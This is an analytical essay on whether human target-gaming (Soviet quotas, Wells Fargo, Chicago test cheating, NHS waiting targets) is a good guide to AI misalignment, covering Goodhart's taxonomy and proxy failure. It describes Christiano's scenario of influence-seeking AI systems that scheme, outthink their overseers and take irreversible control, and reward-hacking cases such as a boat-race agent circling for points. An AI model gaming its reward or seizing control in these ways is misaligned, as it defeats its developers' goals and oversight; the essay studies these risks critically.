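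In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano remarks that most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody is directing it towards goals they like. He doesn't consider this complexity inherently bad. The main question is whether anyone would still be directing such systems.

The second half of *What failure looks like* is about systems that seek influence. Christiano compares them to living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, all of which tend to spread unless something suppresses them. Training could favour a system that wanted influence, since good performance is a way to gain it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. His one reason for hope is that training changes systems gradually and might settle on roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough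 to scheme. If it does not, he fears a chain of automated failures during a war or some other crisis, after which people could not regain control. The companies only illustrate the argument, which depends on what training produces.

Commenters on the post identified two risks of telling the argument as a story. One worried that a vivid scenario would stick in people's minds as the main or only danger. Another thought Christiano's wording misled readers into picturing a world without robot armies, when systems of this kind would end up controlling military force that people could not overcome. This commenter cited a Vox article that took the first scenario to involve human irrelevance and not precisely extinction. Using familiar institutions makes the argument easier to believe, but it can also make the conclusion sound milder than Christiano intended.

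### Companies as slow AIs

In December 2017, two science-fiction writers compared companies to AI more directly and drew different conclusions. Charles Stross, speaking at a hackers' conference in Germany, described corporations as old, slow AIs. He argued that companies have pursued narrow goals of their own for centuries, like the machine people fear will turn the world into paper clips, and that the law has always been slow to catch up with them. He concluded that the history of companies is a guide to what AI may do.

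In BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang used the same resemblance to criticise the fear of AI. He argued that technology executives imagine a superintelligence destroying civilisation to pick more strawberries because their own companies behave that way, pursuing growth without asking whether it is worth the harm. On this view, the fear reveals more about Silicon Valley than about machines, and people should concentrate on restraining companies.

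Chiang may be right about where the fear comes from, but this does not settle whether it is justified. An executive who has watched a company pursue growth above all else might be projecting that experience onto AI, or might have learned from it how a narrow goal can go wrong.

In talks and interviews, Stuart Russell has likened the fossil-fuel industry to an AI system with the wrong objective. The industry maximises profit, climate damage does not count against that profit, and the industry has so far outmanoeuvred much of the effort to stop it. Russell illustrates the same argument elsewhere with the stories of King Midas and the genie.

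Unlike the Midas story, the fossil-fuel case actually happened, and it shows that a harmful objective can survive long after people have recognised the harm. But the companies' objective may not explain the whole problem, because customers want cheap fuel and governments want the tax revenue and jobs. A well-aligned oil company would still have customers who want cheap fuel, whereas the standard worry about AI is that the system pursues something nobody wants.

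### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that corporations are poor models of superintelligence. He made the argument on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas.

A company far outperforms individuals only at work it can divide among many people. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any single engineer could. But a company that wants to win at chess can do little better than hire the strongest player it can find, and in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who chose their moves by vote. A company is also made of people, so other people can largely understand what it is doing. It has not learned to redesign itself to become steadily more intelligent. A superintelligence, as Yudkowsky uses the word, would have none of these limits.

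If he is right, Stross's comparison is too reassuring. People have lived with powerful companies for centuries and have often managed to regulate them, but that experience is weak evidence that they could regulate a system that could outthink every regulator.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against arguments that use companies to show how much an AI could do, or how well people would cope with it. It is much weaker against Russell's comparison, which is about what an optimiser leaves out of its objective, because a company can illustrate a bad objective without being exceptionally intelligent. The objection also applies only weakly to Christiano's first scenario, which requires a very large number of systems that people can no longer correct, but no superintelligence. It applies more to his influence-seeking systems, since he expects them to outthink the people and programs that try to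 suppress them.

### People who know the rules

Corporate fraud could be a poor guide to AI because a banker who forges a signature knowingly breaks a rule, while a training algorithm finds loopholes without any awareness of rules. It is not obvious in which direction the comparison would mislead.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on economics and law to argue that nobody can write a reward function that covers every situation, for much the same reasons that nobody can write such a contract. Designers fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too expensive to deal with, and cannot measure everything they care about.

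In their example, a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and does not mention the vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it. Law and custom add an unwritten term to the contract, and a worker who ignored that term might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot given only the written reward knocks the vase over.

This suggests that stories about people understate the problem, because people start with a protection that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend the point to companies. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, Google had reasons to care, since the error offended its customers, advertisers and employees, but the labelling algorithm had none. The paper calls Google "also an artificial agent", but in this example the company's objective covers far more of what people value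 than the algorithm's does.

Wells Fargo shows how weak the protection of law can be. The law against forgery was clear, but thousands of employees engaged in fraud and other misconduct because their managers rewarded sales and punished shortfalls. The example of the robot and the vase dates from 2018. Language models have since learned a great deal about law and custom from their training text, so they are more like the bank's employees than the robot. Training may well have taught them the rule, and the question is then whether it also rewarded them for breaking it.

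Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves point out a further difference, which is that employees have their own interests and need a reason to cooperate, whereas a designer chooses an AI's goal. They reply that this difference largely disappears once the written reward departs from what the designer wanted. The system then earns reward at the designer's expense, much as an employee might pursue separate interests at an employer's expense.

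Weakening rewards, however, works better for people than for AI. Economists have shown that if an employer can measure only part of a job, it may be better to weaken the rewards for that part. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary, for example, so that they don't spend all their time on test preparation. Wells Fargo did something similar in 2016 when it abolished product sales goals for its branch employees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a weaker reward for speed, so that it also learns to cooperate with other drivers. But a developer can't make the reward constant, as the school does, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns nothing from a reward that never changes. A teacher on a fixed salary may still teach well out of habit, pride or concern for the pupils.

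## Whether the examples are cherry-picked

Records from Hanoi, Riazan and Wells Fargo show that people sometimes game targets or lie about meeting them. They can't show that this is typical, as premise 2 claims, because writers picked these cases for how they turned out, which creates a selection effect. Hardly anyone would repeat a story about a town that paid for dead rats, got them and then ended the scheme. Lists of AI failures have the same weakness.

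### How little ten stories tell

Suppose governments and companies have set 100,000 targets. If people game 0.1 per cent of them, 100 targets are gamed, and if people game half, 50,000 are. A writer who needs ten good stories can find them in either case.

| Share of targets that people game | Gamed targets out of 100,000 | Enough for ten stories? | Chance that 20 randomly chosen targets include no gamed one |
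|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | About 100 | Yes | 98 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 50,000 | Yes | About one in a million |

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before reading the ten stories should still think so afterwards. A random sample of 20 targets would almost certainly show which rate is right. Even one randomly chosen target that turned out to be gamed would be strong evidence for the higher rate, because that result is 500 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The problem with the stories is how writers found them, so ten more found the same way would add very little.

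The stories do provide some evidence. If only one gamed target in a hundred attracted attention, the lower rate would produce about one known case, so finding ten would count against that rate. But nobody knows what share of gamed targets attracts attention. Writers also reuse a small number of cases, so a reader who finds the cobra story in five texts has seen only one case, and that case is doubtful.

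Selection can also make misconduct look rarer than it is, because nobody tells stories about tricks that go unnoticed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen. These companies came under extra scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed, which made frauds already under way more likely to come to light. Their results suggest that outsiders detect only a third of corporate frauds in normal times. They estimate that 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 14 per cent. Counting only the exposed frauds would give about 3 per cent.

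That estimate is far more useful than another example of a scandal. It suggests that corporate fraud is common but that most large companies don't commit it in any given year. However, it covers only securities fraud, and a company can game a target without deceiving its investors.

### The dispute over Soviet efficiency

The 2010 LessWrong post that opened with the nail factory also said that people laugh at such stories because their own societies are generally much better run than the Soviet Union. A commenter called taw disagreed, writing that the Soviet Union got results about as good as other countries did and simply did things differently. Taw cited GDP, access to clean water and electricity, life expectancy and child mortality. On these measures, taw considered the communist countries fairly average and called South America, India, Indonesia and Africa disasters.

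Several people objected. One wrote that about half of Soviet GDP was military spending, which did almost nothing for citizens, but cited no source for the figure. Another pointed out that the state had killed tens of millions of people through work camps, starvation and purges, and that a government which plans the whole economy can easily game its GDP. A third complained that GDP counts worthless goods, such as a giant nail that leaves nobody better off, and called a measure "busted" if it ranks a country with mass starvation equal to one without it.

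Douglas Knight, another commenter, partly defended taw. He doubted that the Soviet Union had inflated its GDP much, because inflated figures would have collapsed when communism ended, and in Poland and Hungary they barely dipped. Russia's fell a long way, but on the most sceptical reading he could imagine, the figure for 1985 had been about one and a half times too high. He added that Western analysts tried to leave worthless goods out of their estimates, and that mass starvation had ended with Stalin. An opponent replied that Stalin was part of the system. Knight wrote that the stories about tiny nails were true, "but they are not representative", and his main complaint was that the stories reinforced false beliefs about Soviet efficiency.

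"True" was too strong. When asked for a source, Knight said that the giant nail was a magazine joke and that he had heard the anecdotes about tiny nails by word of mouth and could not cite them. He instead offered Alec Nove's example of heavy steel sheet, which is better but still semi-anecdotal.

Another commenter proposed East and West Germany as the closest thing to an experiment, since one nation had split into two economies. Taw replied that the ratio of their outputs per head was almost the same in 1990 as in 1950, so the gap must date from the war and the early occupation. A third commenter thought that East Germany should have been catching up because it had been more badly wrecked, and that keeping pace was therefore a relative failure.

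This evidence could not show how often Soviet factories gamed their targets. National output can grow while factories make the wrong things. One of Knight's opponents gave the example of an economy making twice as many shirts as people want and half as many shoes. A country can also do badly for reasons unrelated to targets, such as purges. Showing that the nail factory was unrepresentative, or that it was representative, would have required a count of factories, which nobody in the exchange had. Knight's objection still has force, because whoever generalises from the stories has the burden of proof.

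### Teachers who changed the answers

Hendrycks and colleagues and AISafety.info both use school tests as examples, and one kind of cheating on those tests has been properly counted. Before that count, investigators had usually started from a school that already looked suspicious, which doesn't show how many schools cheat. In 1996, for example, the firm that scored the tests at Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district. In 89 per cent of them, someone had replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Scores fell significantly when the pupils sat the test again.

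Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, studied the whole Chicago school system instead. They had every answer pupils gave on a multiple-choice reading and mathematics test in more than 35,000 classrooms over several years, and looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had tampered with the results. The first was a large jump in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, because pupils whose scores were inflated hadn't learned the material. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to several consecutive questions.

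Strange answers and a suspicious jump in scores can each occur by chance. In ordinary classrooms the two are only weakly related, but among classrooms with the strangest answers, the share with a suspicious jump rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over the ordinary relationship as cheating. To use invented numbers, if that relationship predicts 60 suspicious jumps among the 1,000 classrooms with the strangest answers and there are 200, the method estimates that 140 classrooms cheated, although it can't identify them with certainty.

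An estimated 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms cheated on at least one of the four tests each year, depending on the threshold for "suspicious". The school system then let the researchers retest some classes under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes and held up in the others, which strongly supports the method.

The true rate is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt checked their method by altering real answer sheets. The method detected the change only 4 per cent of the time when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60 per cent of the time when they corrected six answers for half of a class. The estimate also leaves out teachers who gave pupils extra time or filled in the blanks at the end of the test.

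The estimate counts only teachers who committed fraud by changing answers, not those who drilled pupils on likely questions, which is surely a more common way to game the test. It also doesn't show whether the tests did good overall. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that testing policies of this kind can raise achievement.

Their results support part of what the stories suggest. Chicago made the tests much more important in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others, so pressure clearly mattered. But a reader who knew only about Stratfield would be unlikely to guess that, under the same kind of pressure, about 19 in 20 classrooms showed no cheating that the method could detect.

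### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for the National Health Service in England and published a rating for each of its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

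Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission to hospital. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use the system, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

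Some of the improvement was false. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their records so that more responses came in under the eight-minute limit. Spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Other trusts gamed the targets without falsifying anything. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of admission to the department, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

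Bevan and Hood concluded from such evidence that a "significant minority" of organisations gamed the targets, ranging from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they quote. This is much closer to a base rate than anything in the stories, but the low and high figures come from different targets and different kinds of trust. The figures also include falsified records, which count as fraud rather than gaming. Nobody had audited the whole system, and Bevan and Hood write that they cannot accurately estimate how many organisations gamed the targets or tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

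The University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, a short news item, leaves out Bevan and Hood's careful range and describes their 2006 paper as finding that managing by targets "always creates gaming". A reader could easily take this to mean that every target fails, which Bevan and Hood's figures don't support. It could also mean only that someone in a large system will game it, which is hardly in doubt. Gwyn Bevan himself answered no when a medical journal asked the question in the title of Bevan (2009), *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*

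Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested whether one of these targets, the four-hour limit in emergency departments, had caused the harm that critics predicted. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006 to look for gaming and for what they call effort substitution, in which staff neglect whatever the target does not measure. Waiting times had improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted distortions.

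Selection keeps results like this out of the stories. The result does not prove that nobody gamed the target, and later evidence suggests that somebody probably did. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studied the same four-hour limit and found that it distorted medical decisions, with doctors carrying out more treatment in the emergency department and admitting more patients to the wards. The target also cut the time that affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes, and their mortality fell by 14 per cent. If, hypothetically, 50 of every 1,000 such patients would have died without the target, a fall of that size would reduce the number of deaths to about 43.

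An earlier version of the study, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), explains the method behind this result. The records covered visits between April 2011 and March 2013. A very large number of patients left the department at almost exactly four hours, as one would expect if staff were hurrying to meet the target. The researchers used the rest of the distribution to estimate how long these patients would have waited without a target, and then compared treatment and deaths. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders, since the patients used few resources once on the ward. The extra admissions still raised what the government paid hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

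Those placeholder admissions were gaming, because they stopped the clock without serving any clear medical purpose. Yet fewer patients died. Deaths fell more among the groups whose waits the target shortened most, and the fall did not vary with how much the target raised admissions, so the shorter waits probably saved the lives. A true story about the admissions alone would leave a reader thinking the target had failed.

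The estimate does assume that the patients whom staff moved under the limit were much like the others. Gruber and colleagues needed this assumption because they had no untouched group for comparison. Every public hospital in England had the target, and no systematic records of waiting times exist from before it. They found no difference between the patients in the characteristics they could check. Kelman and Friedman may have missed the distortions because they used different data, or the distortions may have grown later. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week was fined more than twice the average payment for a visit for each late patient.

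Other work on hospital targets is less favourable. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, its incoming director Graham Cookson found that the waiting-time targets shortened waits, but at the expense of other measures of quality such as readmission rates. The Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services* warns that targets "may do more harm than good". One of its examples is the British government's promise of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of April 2020, which officials met only by encouraging low-priority testing and changing what counted as a test. This is a good modern case of gaming, but it has the same limits as the older cases as evidence of how often gaming happens.

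There may be no single rate of gaming. *Beyond targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2021) comments on research into how gaming of New Zealand's emergency-department target varied over time and between organisations. *Performance gaming* (2020), a systematic review, concentrates on what drives gaming rather than how often it happens. Reviews of gaming research also tend to inherit the selection problem, because researchers are more likely to write about gaming where they suspect it.

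The studies that do have a denominator cover two places and a few kinds of high-stakes target, so they can't supply a rate for targets in general. Unlike the stories, they show that many people under pressure did not cheat in any way researchers could detect, and that one target hospitals gamed still seems to have saved lives. The Chicago and English figures support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that gaming "is not an unusual phenomenon", and they support it much better than the rat story does. They don't support a claim that targets usually defeat their own purpose.

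### Whether one case is enough

A writer on AI risk could accept all this and reply that the base rate doesn't matter. The argument for containment buildings doesn't depend on most nuclear reactors melting down. If a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, it is enough to know that such failures can happen, and one true case establishes that. On this view, cherry-picking the stories doesn't weaken the argument.

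The reply is partly right, because a low rate can still be alarming when there are many chances to fail. If developers release 1,000 powerful AI systems and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a disastrous failure, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. The rate that made gaming seem unimportant among 100,000 ordinary targets would be intolerable for these systems.

Frequency can also be a poor guide to total harm. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of false financial reporting, notes that the largest 20 per cent of detected income overstatements by companies account for 92 per cent of the total amount overstated. On average, these are 46 times as large as the others. Someone who knew only how often companies misreport, or only what a typical case looks like, would badly underestimate the damage.

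But an existence proof shows only that the probability is above zero. The calculation about 1,000 systems relied on a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster from each. If that chance were one in a billion, the chance of any disaster would be about one in a million. Almost any imaginable disaster is possible, so a writer who wants people to act on this one has to give some reason to think it isn't vanishingly unlikely. The Chicago and English studies help a little, since they estimated that cheating and gaming under high stakes occur at rates of several per cent or more, but they studied teachers and hospital managers rather than AI systems.

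The reply also depends on the harm being severe, which the stories do not establish. Writers chose them for being spectacular, and even so the losses were limited. Hanoi wasted money on rat tails, Wells Fargo paid billions of dollars and carried on as a bank, and Riazan's farms lost much of their livestock. The patients who lost their sight were gravely harmed, but the harm did not spread beyond one hospital's clinics. Nobody could have recorded a failure that killed everyone, so the absence of such a story is weak evidence that it could never happen, but the case for catastrophe still has to come from facts about the AI systems themselves.

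## Four kinds of Goodhart failure and which stories fit them

Teachers in Chicago and hospital managers in England knew how the authorities would judge them, and some used that knowledge to cheat, whereas a simple training algorithm has no representation of the people who wrote its reward. Premise 3 is that institutions and AI training nevertheless fail by the same mechanism. Testing that premise requires specifying the mechanism, and Garrabrant's taxonomy provides four candidates.

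Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever sets a target the regulator. The regulator wants a high value of some goal, G, but can observe only a measure, M, and so accepts any outcome in which M reaches a chosen threshold. Their four kinds of failure (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) are different reasons why G may be lower than the regulator hoped when M is high.

### Noise and extreme values

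In a regressional failure, the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Outcomes with a high M tend to have a high G, but also favourable noise. Suppose exam marks are the sum of knowledge and luck, which are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. On average, luck then accounts for half of a pupil's distance from the average mark, so a pupil who scores 4 marks above average can be expected to be only 2 above average in knowledge. A university that admits the top scorers will find them less able than their marks suggested, but still more able than the pupils it rejected. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure the most fundamental of the four, and unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

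*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant, denies that this is Goodhart's law at all. The measure was imperfect before anyone used it as a target, and it is no worse at the top of the range. I think the objection succeeds even on Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition, which requires the statistical relationship to collapse. In the exam example, each extra mark predicts half a mark of knowledge whether a pupil is 4 marks above average or 40. (The result can change if luck sometimes produces enormous errors.)

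An extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. One version arises because the regulator's model was too simple. Suppose the true relationship is

G = M − 0.05M²

and that the regulator has only seen values of M up to 2. At M = 1 the goal is 0.95, and at M = 2 it is 1.8, so the regulator could easily conclude that the two are nearly equal. In fact the goal peaks at 5 when M is 10, returns to zero when M is 20, and is negative after that. The regulator's data were accurate, but the term that matters at high values was too small to notice at low ones.

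In the other version, the relationship itself changes at some point a:

G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above the speed it can handle. Someone who had learned from ordinary days how readings relate to storm damage would underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

### Acting on the wrong cause

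In the failures described so far, the regulator only selects among outcomes. A causal failure occurs when the regulator intervenes to improve the measure and thereby breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

A thermometer reading is a guide to infection because infection causes fever, which raises the reading. A doctor who gives a drug that lowers only the fever intervenes on an intermediate cause, while a patient who dips the thermometer in cold water manipulates the measure itself. Either action lowers the reading without treating the infection.

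The remaining version involves a shared cause, X:

M = X + error₁ and G = X + error₂

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but one test then predicts the other less well because pupils differ less in the skill that helped make the scores correlate. The first round of training may have been worthwhile, but further training guided by the same measure may achieve little or do harm.

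A causal failure can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. For example, a model may predict wind speeds well until people use it to decide where to build windmills, and build so many that they slow the wind.

### Adversaries and cobra effects

Adversarial failures require a second party, the agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures by whether the regulator has offered the agent an incentive.

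If there is no incentive, they call the failure adversarial misalignment. The agent knows which measure the regulator will use and arranges matters beforehand so that the regulator's choice serves the agent. They name one form of this after Campbell's law and model it with two equations, in which R stands for the regulator and A for the agent:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

An invented example shows how the second equation works. A council scores bids by adding the quality of the work, G_R, to the polish of the presentation, X, which is +3 for a polished bid and −3 for a plain one. A supplier cares about profit, G_A, which is +1 for a profitable job and −1 for an unprofitable one. It can prepare four bids of equal quality, one for each combination of polish and profit. If the council saw all four, it would choose a polished bid, which would be as likely to be unprofitable as profitable. The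 supplier therefore submits only the two bids for which G_A × X is positive, the polished profitable one and the plain unprofitable one. The council picks the polished bid, and the supplier gets its profit without changing the scoring.

Where the regulator does offer an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant speak of cobra effects. The agent's new goal is the old one plus the regulator's measure:

new G_A = old G_A + M_R

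In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds another variable, Y, that affects the measure and that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant, and changes it. In the legend, Y is the number of cobras that people breed. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent adds no new cause and only picks the available options that score best, which produces an extremal failure or worsens a regressional one. The paper calls the colonial episode "supposed", and its definitions don't depend on whether the episode happened.

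*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it is defined by who is involved while the others are defined by statistics. Its author later accepted this mismatch as probably unavoidable. It matters here because Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents produce their effects through the other kinds of failure. "Adversarial" therefore describes who causes a failure, while "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the measure and the goal diverge, so two failures can have the same kind of cause but different mechanisms, or the reverse.

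### Sorting the stories

The same reply suggested fitting well-known examples of perverse incentives and AI failures into the scheme. The table does this for ten cases, though some placements are debatable.

| Case | What went wrong | Closest kind | Does it need someone who understands the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobra legend | People bred snakes for the bounty | Normal cobra effect | Yes |
| Hanoi rats | People cut off tails and released the rats | Normal cobra effect | Yes |
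| Soviet nail joke | A manager chose sizes to suit the quota | Normal cobra effect, with an extremal result | Yes |
| Soviet steel sheet | Mills avoided orders for thin sheet | Non-causal cobra effect | Yes |
| Volkswagen | Software cleaned the exhaust only during tests | Adversarial misalignment | Yes |
| Wells Fargo | Employees opened accounts that nobody wanted | Normal cobra effect | Yes |
| Steele's wedding rings | A government restricted rings to reduce births | Causal | No |
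| Stroke prediction | Billing codes picked out heavy users of health care | Regressional, made worse by an ignored cause | No |
| Chatbot answers | Training produced length without more information | Causal | No |
| Boat race | A program circled for points and never finished | Extremal | No |

All the stories about institutions that writers on AI risk tell, or might tell, are adversarial except the one about wedding rings. In each adversarial story, someone knew what the authorities would count and acted accordingly. Steele invented the wedding-ring story to explain what Goodhart originally meant, and it is much less interesting than the others.

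The Volkswagen case is hard to classify because approval to sell a car is both a selection and an incentive. It would be a normal cobra effect if one stressed the incentive. The classification also depends on who counts as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant note that when a teacher changes pupils' grades, the failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator and of a different kind if the teacher is an agent whom someone else supervises. Wells Fargo executives were in both positions when they inflated the cross-sell metric, because it was their own measure and they also reported it to investors.

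None of the three AI cases requires anyone to understand a rule. Patients who visited doctors often were not trying to influence a stroke model. In the chatbot case, informativeness tends to make answers both longer and better, but training acted on length directly. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* quotes another case, in which a programmer was teaching an agent to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the trial without a penalty. Inside the room, penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with a score of zero. The post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* covers only the kinds of failure that need no second party.

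A defender of premise 3 could reply that the boat-racing program is itself the second party. Its designers gave it a goal by rewarding it, and it got high scores by circling, a method they had overlooked. This fits the formula for a normal cobra effect if the old goal is left blank, and the formula doesn't require the agent to understand anything.

I think this reply is correct but leaves out how the agent finds the loophole. Simple trial-and-error training might never find a loophole that takes ten deliberate steps and gives no reward until the last, even though a person might think of it in an afternoon.

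### Algorithms as the injured party

The adversarial mechanism operates in machine learning when people are the adversaries. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the American energy company Enron as an example. Some electricity markets use an algorithm to set prices and production by known criteria. A company that owns power plants or power lines can use those criteria to schedule maintenance that moves prices in its favour, which Manheim says Enron did legally.

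Goodhart himself has analysed a case of this type. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest past records and publishes it. The people the statistician assesses afterwards can see the formula and, at a cost, alter their data to get a more favourable prediction.

In the simplest version, the formula gives one item of data a weight of β, and altering that item by a costs the person ca²/2, where c sets how expensive manipulation is. The person gains βa, so they do best by choosing a = β/c. That raises the prediction by β²/c, an increase that Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias.

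Suppose a lender's formula has β = 2 and c = 4. Each applicant inflates the item by half a unit, which adds 1 point to the credit score at a cost equivalent to half a point. The lender can foresee this and subtract 1 point from everyone. The scores are then accurate again, but applicants still have to inflate their data, because an honest one would score a point too low. Everyone therefore bears the half-point cost and ends up with the same score as if nobody had inflated anything.

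The right correction depends on how the cost of manipulation varies. If it depends on the percentage by which people inflate their data, subtracting a constant doesn't work, and the lender must reduce the weight instead, in this example from 2 to about 1.46. With many items of data, the simple version of the bias grows with the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard method for keeping a model from fitting noise in its data, limits this sum and so limits the bias too. But a statistician who cares only about accuracy will set the limit too loosely for society, because applicants bear the cost of manipulation. Averaging two different formulas reduces that cost.

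Their general method is to take the honest records, work out how the people in them would have manipulated each candidate formula, and choose the formula that predicts best after that manipulation. This is Lucas's remedy of building people's reactions into the model, applied to machine learning.

The paper opens with Goodhart's sentence about regularities that collapse, but in the simplest version of its model the regularity holds. Every applicant's score rises by the same amount, so the ranking is the same as if they had all been honest. This result requires that the lender know the cost of manipulation and that the cost be the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart cite other work in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias.

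For premise 3, it matters who does the gaming. In the model, applicants game the learning algorithm's formula, whereas in reward hacking the learned system itself games the developer's measure. Goodhart's own treatment of machine learning therefore supports a warning to lenders and insurers much more directly than a warning about AI systems that game their rewards.

Manheim describes further failures among several AI systems or people, and some involve no ill will. He lists five types:

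- several parties together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee
- parties with compatible goals get in each other's way
- one party exploits gaps in another's model
- one party feeds another false or selected evidence
- one party takes control of the system on which another depends

A biology book on Amazon once reached a price of tens of millions of dollars because two pricing programs each set their price based on the other's. For example, if one program charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the rival charges 0.99 times the first one's, each round multiplies the price by 1.287, and after 53 rounds a $20 book costs more than $12 million. Either rule might work well against a human bookseller. Neither program was gaming anything, and neither seller's rule would have produced the price alone.

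In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim says all such failures are really single-agent failures triggered by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That agrees with reading "adversarial" as describing who applies the optimization pressure. It also means stories about crowds responding to a target may resemble many interacting AI systems more closely than the training of a single system.

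### One mechanism or several

Some definitions put human and machine failures in the same category by describing only their results. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. This covers King Midas's wish, a student who copies a classmate's homework, and the boat race. But the shared result doesn't show that these failures have the same mechanism.

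John and colleagues do claim a shared mechanism, which they call proxy failure. They argue that two conditions together create pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. The regulator must reward or select agents according to the proxy, and the system must be complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy are at least partly independent of the goal.

Some possible causes help only the goal, some help both the goal and the proxy, and some help only the proxy. In a school with an exam target, reading for pleasure might help only the goal, good teaching of the syllabus might help both, and drilling pupils on likely questions might help only the proxy. The target is meant to encourage good teaching, but drilling often takes less work, so teachers tend to shift their effort towards it, possibly at the expense of reading.

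On this theory, an agent need not be a person or act deliberately. Opossum mothers can give birth to more young than they have teats, and one researcher watched 18 newborns compete for 13. The race favours healthy young, but it also favours any that put their limited resources into strong forelimbs. Natural selection produces this shortcut without any newborn understanding the race. In the theory's account of AI, the agents are the strategies a system might adopt, and training selects among them. John and colleagues credit AI research with showing that proxy failure doesn't require intentional gaming.

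This is the best available defence of premise 3. It explains how a rat catcher's plan and a robot's accidental double scan can belong together: both are easy ways to raise a measure, and both persist because raising the measure is rewarded. It also doesn't assume that a training algorithm thinks like a person.

The theory is more modest than the stories. John and colleagues compare their term to "market failure" and say it means divergence between proxy and goal, which is often only partial. School grades can inflate for years and still distinguish better pupils from worse ones. Other forces can also limit the divergence. A firm whose internal targets stray too far from profit may go bankrupt, and animals that fall for misleading signals leave fewer descendants. John and colleagues also write that nobody has rigorously tested the hypothesis that greater complexity makes failure more likely.

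Their diagram of the mechanism shows effort moving away from the goal. This doesn't fully cover their opening example, because rat farming would harm the goal directly, and they acknowledge that Hanoi would need an extra arrow. So even if the theory is right, it gives a reason to expect wasted effort and a misleading measure, but it doesn't show that stronger optimisation will leave things worse than before. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent attempts to separate cases where optimising a proxy helps the real goal from cases where it harms it, and they consider causality central to those attempts.

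In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on John and colleagues, Pernu (2024) objects that their vocabulary undermines their aim. They want a mechanism more basic than human intention, but they describe it in terms of goals, agents and failure, which Pernu finds misleading. Whether something has failed depends on whose purposes one adopts. When a person becomes addicted to a drug, the brain's dopamine system may be working as it should, and the addiction is a failure only from the point of view of the whole person.

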